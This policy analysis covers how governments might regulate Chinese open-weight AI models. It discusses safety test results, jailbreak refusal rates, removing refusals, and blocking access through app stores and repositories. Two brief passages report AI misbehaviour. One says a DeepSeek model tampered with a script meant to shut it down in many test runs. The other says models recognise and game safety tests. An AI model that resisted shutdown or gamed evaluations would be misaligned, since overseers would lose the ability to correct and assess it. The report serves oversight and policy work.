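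The October draft is near the lenient end of that range, which supports Webster's reading for now. But it would also make the rules much easier to tighten later. Companies would have to register their strongest models before release, so the ministry would know about them in advance and could replace the automatic licence with an ordinary one for any model above the limits. Officials could then refuse the licence, which might be the most useful safeguard on a downloadable Chinese model.

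Companies may also close their models without being ordered to. Alibaba released the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API. Webster thinks this was probably for business reasons, since Alibaba has a large cloud service to sell. With Qwen 3.8, the company resumed publishing the weights of its top model.

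## What tests show about safeguards inside and outside the rules

Chinese laboratories publish little about whether their models could help criminals. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. For nine of those 31, the result was available at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested more models privately, and many of the older models were too weak to be dangerous. Still, outsiders depend mostly on government testers in London and Washington to learn what Kimi K3 would do for a hacker.

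### Kimi K3 as a hacker

The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 together and published the results on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's launch. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyber skills and compares K3 with GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model for hacking, and with the leading American models.

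One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each one, the model has to build the most powerful attack it can, up to running code of the attacker's choice on the target. The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

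| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Vulnerabilities where the model ran its own code | 0 of 41 | Not stated | 20 of 41 |
| Step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Shen (2026) reports the American average on ExploitBench in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* and notes that the averaged models are unnamed.

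K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable hosted models completed it in six or seven. The testers concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it access, which an intruder with a stolen password could do. Most real networks would be harder to attack than the test network, The Last Ones, which had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built route to the target.

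K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the network, so its failures seem to reflect a lack of skill. But the test does not show whether American safeguards would have done better, because the testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as software that scans requests, to measure their full ability. The public can't use the models in that form. A weaker model that always tries may be more useful to someone intent on misuse than a stronger one that stops.

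The gap in skill also depends on which American models K3 is compared with. Two weeks earlier, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gave Anthropic's Opus 4.8 a score of 38% on ExploitBench and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 41%. Scores from the two reports don't match exactly, since GLM-5.2 got 21% in one and 24% in the other, but K3 was evidently much closer to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 than to the leaders. The estimate of K3's overall cyber ability is also rough, because it is based only on ExploitBench.

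### From DeepSeek to GLM-5.2

In September 2025 CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. In one test it sent overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to answer what it would normally refuse. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of the requests, against 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. That gap is too large to put down to presentation, although the announcement had an obvious political side, with the commerce secretary declaring that "American AI dominates."

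GLM-5.2 did much better on blatant requests in July 2026. CAISI wrote 30 requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose and tested each model with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests even with the jailbreak, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI may not have used the same requests and jailbreaks in both years, so the results don't measure progress precisely, but they show that at least one Chinese laboratory can train a model to refuse most clearly malicious requests.

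CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten ExploitBench tasks with no malicious framing and up to 300 turns for each, and the model never refused. A misuser therefore only has to leave out the motive to get the model's help. More refusal training would not easily fix this, because security staff make the same requests for legitimate work.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than American ones. CAISI scored whether a model answered and how detailed the answer was, but not whether it was correct. The results therefore show that GLM-5.2 has weaker safeguards than the American models, but not how much its answers would help someone make a weapon.

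These tests have come irregularly. CAISI examined Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and DeepSeek V4 in April 2026, mostly for capability. A former State Department official recalls in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. A warning that comes months after people have downloaded a model is of little use to a hospital's security team. AISI's published tests covered only American systems until 2026.

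### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot announced that it had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of K3's successor (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the new model matched a hosted Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed the hardest network.

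K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes a set-up like the one in July. The testers disabled the American model's safeguards but ran K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offers it through its API. Moonshot may really have weakened the model, since no outsider knows how well it would have done otherwise. But the version it published is still the best open-weight model at hacking that AISI has tested.

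In July AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best hosted ones by four to seven months in cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In December it thought the gap had broadly held, while both open-weight and hosted models had become more capable. The lag in cyber skills is therefore probably longer than the roughly three months Raschka measured for general ability.

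### Grades for safety practice

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades AI companies twice a year in its *AI Safety Index*. For the July 2026 edition (Future of Life Institute, 2026), seven outside experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence was mostly public documents, plus a survey that five of the companies answered.

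Three of the areas are most relevant to misuse. Risk assessment covers tests for dangerous capabilities and whether outsiders can test a model before release. Current harms covers scores on safety benchmarks, real incidents and military use. Safety frameworks covers the companies' published plans for handling severe risks. The overall grade also includes existential safety, governance (such as protection for whistleblowers) and information sharing. The table gives overall scores out of 4.3. The December figures come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

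| Company | Based in | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment, 2026 | Current harms, 2026 | Safety frameworks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | US | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | UK, US-owned | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | US | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- |
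| Z.ai | China | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | US | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | Not graded | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The Chinese companies did worst on risk assessment, where the reviewers found almost nothing to assess. They did better on current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba both scored higher than Meta, xAI and Mistral. Because the index depends so heavily on what companies disclose, a laboratory that tests carefully but publishes nothing gets much the same grade as one that doesn't test. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges this problem, and it gave the reviewers a guide to China's rules so that they would not judge Chinese companies only by Western habits of disclosure.

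### Whether regulation explains the difference

The three companies at the top all have duties under Western frontier laws, and the Chinese companies are in the lower half. The timing suggests that regulation did not cause this difference. Anthropic released Opus 4, one of the American models in CAISI's 2025 comparison, in May 2025, before the EU's duties for model developers applied and before California passed SB 53. The large American laboratories had also begun publishing safety frameworks voluntarily before the laws required a similar document.

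Grades in the Future of Life Institute's index were about as far apart before the laws took effect. Scores ranged from 0.37 to 2.64 in the summer 2025 edition and from 0.33 to 2.66 a year later.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, between the two latest editions, so they allow a rough before-and-after comparison. The five American-owned companies averaged 1.87 in December 2025 and 1.78 in July 2026. The three Chinese companies averaged 1.04 and then 0.74. The gap grew from 0.83 to 1.04, but only because the Chinese scores fell further. If the law had quickly improved safety practice, the American average should have risen. This suggests that the laws had not yet changed much, but the evidence is weak, because the index added two indicators and a reviewer between the editions, and the EU's AI Office could not fine anyone until August.

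Some developers inside the rules also score very badly. Mistral, which is based in the EU and signed the whole Code of Practice, came last, with no full safety framework of its own. xAI signed the code's safety chapter and got an F. The reviewers found no procedure at xAI for making a release decision based on a failed safety test.

The index can't settle the question, because one of its indicators is whether a company has signed the EU's code. A company can therefore score higher by signing, even if its models are no safer.

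Regulation seems to have had some effect on what developers publish. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. But over the same period, all of them except xAI weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if a model became too dangerous, in some cases because competitors might not do the same. The index may contain better evidence for Chinese regulation than for Western regulation, because the reviewers say the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely reflect the rules they face at home rather than voluntary safety work.

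Capability may explain more of the difference than law does. A developer whose model can't do much harm has little reason to build elaborate safeguards, and American laboratories developed dangerous capabilities first. MiniMax's behaviour fits this explanation. In testing, it found that its new M4 model could discover serious unknown flaws in widely used software and attack MiniMax's own systems. In *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, published in the state-run Global Times, Ma (2026) reports that the company then restricted some abilities in the public version and planned to offer them only to selected Chinese research institutions. No Western law is known to have prompted this, although Beijing's draft export controls may have.

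Test results also depend on how a company releases its models, which overlaps with nationality. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights, without the filters that Z.ai might add on its own service, but tested the American models' refusals with their filters on. This fairly reflects what a misuser would encounter, but it doesn't separate the effect of a laboratory's training from that of its decision to publish the weights. Filters can make a large difference. When Concordia AI tested whether a DeepSeek model would tamper with a script meant to shut it down, the model did so in 40% of cases without the provider's filters and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

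Language may also affect test results. Chinese developers prepare their models for a domestic assessment that is presumably mostly in Chinese, so English questions may expose gaps in their refusal training. Models also increasingly recognize tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never doing so to doing so nearly as often as American ones. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. A model that identifies a scenario as a likely test might refuse more than usual, or might help because nobody would get hurt. The House Homeland Security Committee also warned in November that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations miss.

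A better test would compare a Chinese open-weight model with one from a developer that SB 53 covers, such as Meta's Muse Spark Open, using the same requests and no added filters. Until someone does that, any estimate of how much of the difference is due to the law is a guess. The law probably accounts for a small part of the difference in safeguards and a somewhat larger part of the difference in documents.

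### What a rule on refusals can achieve

Even a perfect refusal score would be weak evidence that a model with published weights can withstand determined misuse, because people can remove the refusals. CAISI therefore calls its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. It tested what a person can get by typing requests, but did not test any version with the built-in refusals removed.

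Suppose a law required every frontier model to refuse 99% of the dangerous requests on an official list. Moonshot could train its next model to pass, and a regulator could download the weights to confirm it. The law would help on Moonshot's own chatbot, where users can't alter the model, and it would stop people who give up easily. But anyone willing to do the slight extra work of removing the refusals would have a model as capable as before.

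When a model's weights are published, a regulator would do better to limit what the model can do once its refusals are removed. A developer could meet such a limit in two main ways.

### Removing knowledge or holding back the weights

A developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. A misuser who removes the model's refusals would still have to find the missing material and train the model on it, which takes expertise as well as computing power.

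Filtering should work better for biology than for hacking. The knowledge most useful for making a pathogen more dangerous is fairly specialised, and a model without it could still write letters, fix code and explain how vaccines work. Hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. The knowledge needed to repair a flaw in V8, for example, includes much of what is needed to exploit one. A filter strict enough to prevent attacks would therefore probably ruin the model for software developers, who are among its best customers.

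Filtering has other weaknesses. A user can give the model the missing documents or connect it to a search engine. A laboratory that trains on another model's answers would have to filter those too. Outsiders can't easily tell how thoroughly a developer has filtered. K3.1 Pro matched a leading American model despite Moonshot's announcement about it. MiniMax's restrictions on M4 will work much better if the public version lacks the dangerous skills than if it only refuses to use them.

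The more reliable option is to withhold the weights and offer the model only as a service, at least for a time. DeepSeek adopted a policy on 3 December that allows this. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that the company will approve online services and published weights separately. It will test the weights without the filters on its own service, checking for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation and loss of control, and will not publish a model if it finds the risk unacceptable. This promise is clearer than any that the leading Chinese companies had made before. However, testing without the service's filters is not the same as testing with the model's refusals removed.

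DeepSeek decides how closely to review a model by comparing it with other companies' models. A model weaker than the best open-weight one in a given area can be released after ordinary safety tests. One that equals or beats it needs approval from an internal ethics committee, and one that equals the best hosted models needs proof of a wide safety margin. This is partly reasonable, because publishing a weaker model adds little to what a misuser can already download. But the standard changes whenever a stronger open-weight model is released. Now that anyone can download K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek can release a model slightly weaker at hacking with the lightest review, and if other laboratories adopt the same rule, one careless release will weaken the review required at all of them.

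Holding back a model also gives software companies less time to find and fix flaws than it seems to. If DeepSeek waits six months, they get the full six months only if no other laboratory, such as Moonshot or Alibaba, publishes an equally capable model first.

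## Blocking services, model repositories and government use

European or American officials have little hope of making a laboratory in Hangzhou withdraw a model they consider dangerous. They can instead try to keep the model from people in their own countries by ordering internet providers, cloud companies and model repositories to cut off access to it.

DeepSeek has been the main target of such measures since January 2025. Regulators acted against its chatbot to protect personal data, and governments removed it from official computers because they feared spying. The results are the best available evidence of how well blocking works, although neither aim has much to do with misuse.

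### Five routes to a user in Turin

Someone in Turin who wants to use a DeepSeek model can go to the company's website or use a product that calls its API. They can also use a copy hosted by a Western cloud company, download the weights from a repository such as Hugging Face, or run a copy already on their own machine. A government would have to close each route separately.

| Route | Who could receive an order to block it | What would still get through |
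|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's website | DeepSeek; internet providers | Anyone with a VPN |
| DeepSeek's API | DeepSeek; internet providers; payment companies | Requests passed on by a company abroad |
| A Western cloud host | The host | Hosts in other countries; weights that customers load onto rented servers |
| A model repository | The repository | Mirrors, renamed copies and earlier downloads |
| A copy on the user's machine | Only the user | Nearly all use |

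An internet provider can block a website by refusing to look up its address or carry traffic to it. Blocking DeepSeek's site is cheap and disrupts few unrelated services, since the site offers little except its own services. But users can get around the block within minutes by using a VPN.

The API is harder to block because many people use it without knowing. Fedasiuk notes that several American developers build DeepSeek or Qwen into their products by sending requests to servers in China. Each request to DeepSeek's V3 model could carry up to 100,000 words. If a product's server is in Singapore, an internet provider in Turin sees only the user's connection to Singapore. A government could also order payment companies to stop dealing with DeepSeek, but a reseller abroad could pay DeepSeek instead.

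A Western company that runs the model itself and sells the answers is the easiest to control, because it has a business address and can stop offering a model the same day. Cloud companies that rent out empty servers are harder to control, because they don't normally inspect what customers load onto them.

Hugging Face could delete a model's page if a court with power over the company ordered it to. An internet provider can see that a customer is connecting to Hugging Face, but encryption hides which page they open, so the provider would have to block the whole library. Deleting the page would not remove the model from circulation, since people can download DeepSeek and Qwen from dozens of mirrors and other platforms, according to Fedasiuk. China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, but developers there get the same files from mirrors and domestic libraries.

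A model copied to a user's own machine can run without any other company's services. A government could make it a crime to possess certain weights, but to enforce the law, the police would have to find the copies.

Blocking therefore works best on hosted services, which already have some oversight, and worst on private copies, which have none.

### Italy's order against DeepSeek

DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide in late January 2025, after the company released its R1 model. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) traces how regulators responded. On 28 January Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, on what legal grounds, and whether it stored the data in China.

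DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to. It said it had removed its app from Italian app stores and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Garante confirmed that the app was gone, but found that the website still worked in Italy and that registered users could still use the service. On 30 January, two days after its first letter, the Garante banned DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data and opened a formal investigation.

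The GDPR covers companies outside Europe that offer services to people in Europe. The Garante objected, among other things, that DeepSeek's privacy policy was only in English and did not give a legal ground for each use of personal data. It also found that storing the data in China breached the law's security requirements. It did not assess whether the chatbot would help someone write malware.

A chatbot has to process what users type in order to answer them, so the order in effect banned the service. But it applied only to DeepSeek's own handling of data. It didn't affect people in Italy who ran the model's weights on their own computers, because they sent DeepSeek nothing, or European companies that hosted the model, because they were responsible for their own customers' data.

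DeepSeek complied with some of the Garante's demands. By mid-February it had added a section on European law to its privacy policy, and in late May it appointed a representative in the EU. The Italian ban was still in force a year after it began.

### South Korea's suspension

South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, had to email its questions to DeepSeek because the company had no representative in the country. Within days the commission found that DeepSeek had been sending personal data, including people's prompts, without proper consent to other companies such as ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

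The commission asked DeepSeek to suspend the app, and DeepSeek removed it from Korean app stores on 15 February. Existing users kept their access. Over the next two months, DeepSeek appointed a local representative, wrote a privacy policy in Korean and stopped sending prompts to the ByteDance group. On 24 April, the commission published its findings and told the company to delete the data it had transferred, improve its security and meet several other conditions. DeepSeek accepted, and the app returned on 28 April.

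Christakis and Raj call DeepSeek's behaviour "selective engagement." They think it cooperated more in South Korea partly because the commission's record of tough enforcement made the threat credible. The Korean approach may also have worked better because it gave DeepSeek a list of things to fix and a quick way to return to the app stores.

None of the fixes concerned misuse, so DeepSeek could have met all the commission's conditions without making R1 block harmful prompts. According to Fedasiuk, R1 did not block a single harmful prompt when the American company Cisco tested it in early 2025.

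In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Suspending the app would not have stopped this attack, whether the attacker ran downloaded weights or used the API from abroad.

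### Other regulators and the effect on use

Elsewhere in Europe, regulators mostly asked questions or issued warnings. The Irish regulator wrote to DeepSeek on 29 January 2025, but no outcome was public a year later. Greece's regulator opened an investigation, while those in Luxembourg and Lithuania advised people to be careful. In February the EU's data-protection authorities set up a joint task force on AI enforcement and discussed a "quick response team."

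Berlin's regulator went further in May 2025, when it asked DeepSeek to remove its apps from German stores, stop sending data to China or comply with the GDPR. When DeepSeek did none of these, the regulator turned to the app stores, as the next section describes.

Christakis thinks the Berlin regulator's case against DeepSeek rests on a doubtful reading of the GDPR. The regulator relied on the rules for transferring data out of the EU, but guidelines from the EU's data-protection authorities say those rules do not apply when a foreign company collects data directly from its users. DeepSeek would still have to meet the GDPR's other requirements, so a case based on those might have been stronger.

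DeepSeek's share of the chatbot market has stayed low in the West, which Christakis and Raj attribute to regulatory friction. Worldwide, downloads rose by 960% in the nine months after R1's release. Christakis and Raj cite Microsoft research in which DeepSeek held 89% of the Chinese market, 43% of the Russian one and roughly half of the market in Belarus (56%) and Cuba (49%).

The orders probably explain only part of the difference. Most Western countries never blocked the public from using DeepSeek, and its share was low there too. ChatGPT was already well established in those countries, and publicity about privacy concerns may have deterred people as much as any legal order did.

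Market shares for the chatbot also leave out much of the use of Chinese models, such as American firms' heavy use through OpenRouter, where many companies host them. A European firm worried about data in China can run DeepSeek's weights on a European server. That solves the privacy problem but removes any monitoring DeepSeek did on its own service, so protection against misuse depends on the new host.

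### Bans on government computers

Many governments have kept DeepSeek off their own devices. Christakis and Raj list Australia, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Canada and several European countries, besides the United States. The main concerns were that Chinese intelligence services could get hold of official data and that the software might have security flaws.

American states moved first, with Texas, New York and Virginia restricting DeepSeek through their executive branches in early 2025. One executive order quoted in Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) covers state employees' devices, contractors using state equipment and anyone using a state wireless network. A visitor to a state office is therefore barred from opening DeepSeek's website on the building's Wi-Fi, but could run a downloaded copy of the model offline on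 their own laptop.

Federal rules now cover most of the US government, though they name different developers.

| Measure | Who has to stop using what | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 of the 2026 defence act | The Defense Department: AI from DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, and companies tied to China, Russia, North Korea or Iran | Law, with case-by-case waivers |
| Section 6604 of the same act | Intelligence agencies: DeepSeek | Law |
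| Homeland Security order 2026-01 | Civilian agencies: DeepSeek, its affiliates and products built on its technology | Issued on 24 July, published on 20 October |
| No Adversarial AI Act | All federal agencies: AI from foreign adversaries | Still a bill in October |

The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the Defense Department's ban on DeepSeek. Waivers are available for research and national security work, according to the legislation tracker Legis1. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* explains that the ban also covers companies on certain government lists or under foreign influence. It can therefore apply to other laboratories.

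The Homeland Security order is narrower in that respect. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the order rests on a 2018 law about the security of government supply chains. Agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they have, though they can ask for exceptions. The order does not cover national security systems. It also does not cover Moonshot or Z.ai, so a civilian agency could replace DeepSeek with Moonshot's Kimi K3 without violating the order.

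The No Adversarial AI Act would cover Chinese models generally. According to The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over ‘threat’* (2025), the government would publish a list of AI models from foreign adversaries and update it every 180 days. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), the bill's sponsor, John Moolenaar, was still describing what it would do "if passed". Two other proposals on government use were the China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) in the House and section 1651 of the Senate's 2027 defence authorisation bill, which also deals with derivative models. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December.

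These bans may protect official documents, but they do little to prevent misuse. Private companies and individuals in the United States can still use DeepSeek (*US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, The Korea Times, 2026), and so can someone planning an attack on a hospital.

The bans could also affect the private sector, because a software company that sells to both the Pentagon and private customers might drop Chinese models from all its products instead of maintaining two versions. In Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*, Senator Tom Cotton argues that the government should also prohibit contractors from using Chinese models, because the weights may contain backdoors and audits offer only limited assurance. Under such a ban, fewer businesses would build on these models, but anyone could still download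 them.

### Can anyone trace a model's descent?

A ban that names DeepSeek is easy to evade if a supplier can alter the model and rename it. The Homeland Security order therefore also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations." An agency may have trouble identifying those products.

The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese models with the telephone network equipment of Huawei and ZTE, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove. According to PolicyRisk, S. 4784, a Senate bill on defence funding for 2027, would give the Defense Secretary 180 days to plan how to find and deal with equipment in the electricity grid that foreign adversaries control. Models would be much harder to find than physical equipment, such as a radio on a mobile phone mast, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another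 product without disclosing where it came from.

A definition of a derivative model first has to settle how much of the original must remain. Fine-tuning starts from the parent model's weights and adjusts them:

W′ = W + Δ

Here W stands for the parent's weights, W′ for the new model's weights and Δ for the changes. After light fine-tuning Δ is small, so an investigator with both sets of files can compare them number by number and find a near-perfect match. Two models trained separately from different random starting points would hardly match. A developer can disguise the link by rearranging the weights without changing the model's answers, but an investigator can often undo this.

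Merged and heavily retrained models are harder to classify. A model made by averaging the weights of a Chinese model and an American one descends equally from both. If a developer keeps only a few of the original layers and retrains the rest, the law needs a cut-off, which will be somewhat arbitrary. A rule that counted every trace of a Chinese model would cover a company that had fine-tuned Qwen on its own computers and never sent Alibaba anything. Fedasiuk warns that a broad ban could catch thousands of derivative models whose makers have no connection with China's security services.

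A distilled model shares no weights with its teacher, so comparing weights can't show that one was distilled from the other. Investigators might find account records or suspiciously similar phrasing, but models also pick up each other's phrases from the internet. A definition that included distillation would also classify some models oddly. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on Claude's answers, K3 would count as a derivative of an American model as well as a Chinese one.

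Even direct copying can be hard to prove. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B, and concluded that Huawei had built its model from Alibaba's. Huawei denied this, although both sets of weights were public and anyone could check the comparison.

An agency that buys access to a hosted product usually sees only the product's answers. Asking the model who made it is unreliable, since models trained on other models' outputs sometimes give the wrong name. The agency therefore has to rely mainly on what the supplier declares. There is some reason to trust these declarations, because a supplier that knowingly lies to win a federal contract risks triple damages under the False Claims Act. But honest suppliers still have the problem of finding out what their own suppliers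 used.

Fedasiuk proposes that the Commerce Department require repositories to document where models come from and scan them for signs of tampering. By April 2025, the security company Protect AI had found about 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face. Such checks would help mainly by protecting people who download models, but an attacker who wants a model without safeguards can ignore the results.

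A rule to prevent misuse should in any case depend on what a model can do, rather than on which model it was derived from. A version of Qwen without any knowledge of dangerous pathogens, for example, is safer than an American open-weight model with its refusals removed.

### Banning dangerous weights

MacCarthy proposes such a rule. He would ban any model, open-weight or not, that failed the government review he wants. To illustrate the danger, he describes a researcher at the non-profit CivAI who asked a Chinese model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic. The model answered, which is worrying even though the answer may not have been a working recipe.

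The journalist Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, thinks such a ban would fail because "once weights are published, they are shared globally in minutes." Law-abiding American companies and researchers would lose access, while criminals abroad would download the files anyway. Fedasiuk also thinks a ban on Chinese models would be unenforceable.

MacCarthy answers that governments ban many things that some people still obtain, from guns to child sexual abuse material. He argues that a misuser would need a repository such as Hugging Face, or a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that the US can give orders to all of them. Outlawed models would move to the dark web, where ordinary companies and users would be reluctant to go.

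He overstates how much a misuser depends on those companies. Mirrors of popular models already exist, and anyone with a copy can pass it on. His argument about computing power is better. A model as large as Kimi K3 won't run on an ordinary machine, so most people would have to rent hardware or pay a company that runs it. If American and European hosts had to drop the model, casual misusers would lose the easiest way to use it.

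A determined misuser could rent an empty server and load the weights. Eight chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each can just hold K3's 1.4 terabytes:

8 × 192 = 1,536 gigabytes, or about 1.5 terabytes

To stop this, a government would have to make cloud companies check who rents such servers and perhaps what they run on them. That would affect many legitimate customers, and a person misusing a model could still look for a server in a country without those checks. MacCarthy accepts that offshore computing is the real enforcement problem and hopes an agreement with China could address it.

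A ban on a Meta model could take effect before anyone outside the company had a copy, but a ban on a Moonshot model would normally come after the first downloads. Peng's objection is therefore strong for Chinese models but much weaker for American ones. A ban that worked only on American developers would leave the most capable Chinese weights in circulation.

A US ban might also face a constitutional challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about publishing encryption programs, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A developer could claim the same protection for model weights, although people can't read billions of numbers the way they read source code. Even if a court agreed, the government could argue that the danger justified a narrow ban.

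Fedasiuk suggests a milder rule, under which American cloud companies could offer only models that meet minimum standards on safety tests, such as CAISI's tests of resistance to jailbreaks. This would keep poorly guarded models off major services without outlawing them. But GLM-5.2 refuses most openly malicious requests while helping with exploits when nobody mentions a harmful purpose, so a model like it might pass the tests and still be useful to attackers. Requiring the companies that host models to watch for misuse and close suspicious accounts might work better, since they can do so whatever the model's developer has done.

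### What defenders and businesses would lose

A ban on foreign open-weight models could harm the people it is meant to protect, as Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in shows. After hosted models blocked the work, its staff used GLM 5.2 to reconstruct the timeline, identify the credentials the intruders had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Because the model ran on Hugging Face's own hardware, the company did not have to send sensitive data to anyone else. Uren cites this case in arguing against an outright ban, and says the models are also cheaper for American companies.

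Businesses would have to replace models that already work. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, have used Chinese open-weight models for tasks such as customer assistance and programming. The House Homeland Security Committee, which is alarmed by this use, says replacing such models can take months.

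A ban limited to Chinese models would hurt defenders less now than it would have in July, because Meta and Amazon have since published strong open-weight models. MacCarthy's ban would be based on how dangerous a model is, wherever it was made, so it could cover those models as well. A model that can analyse a sophisticated attack may also be able to help carry one out, which makes it more likely to fail a safety review.

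The government could exempt security teams, much as Anthropic and OpenAI give selected defenders access to their strongest hacking models. An investigator who has just found an intruder can't wait weeks for a licence, so teams would need approval in advance. Hugging Face could probably arrange that, but a small hospital with no security staff might not know it needed permission until after a break-in.

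## Removing AI apps from app stores

Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, decided against fining DeepSeek in 2025 because she could not have enforced a fine in China, according to The Edge Singapore. She turned to Apple and Google instead.

Outside China, most people get their phone apps from Apple or Google. Both companies are American and run their European stores through Irish subsidiaries, so regulators in the US and Europe can take them to court. A popular listing also spreads a chatbot very quickly. Christakis and Raj note that within days of R1's release, DeepSeek overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US chart.

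An app can also disappear from one country's app store while remaining available in others, as DeepSeek's did in Italy, so a regulator can limit a removal request to its own country.

### The Berlin notice

On 27 June 2025, seven weeks after asking DeepSeek to fix its data practices or withdraw, Kamp's office reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. It used Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That article lets anyone report illegal material to the company hosting it.

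The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) alleged that DeepSeek had breached Article 46(1) of the GDPR, which requires special safeguards before personal data goes to a country whose privacy protection the EU has not recognised as adequate. DeepSeek was sending chat histories, uploaded files and location data to China, which has no such recognition, and had not convinced the office that the data would be as safe there as in the EU. The GDPR applied because DeepSeek offered the app to Germans, with a store description in German. The published allegations did not cover misuse of the chatbot.

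Apple and Google had to consider the notice promptly and decide whether to block the app in Germany, but Article 16 did not oblige them to block it. A store that leaves up material it knows to be illegal can lose its protection from liability. However, a notice establishes that knowledge only if a careful company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Kamp's claim required such an examination, because the stores would have had to assess Chinese surveillance law and decide whether the GDPR's transfer rules applied at all, which Christakis doubts. They therefore took little legal risk by refusing to block the app.

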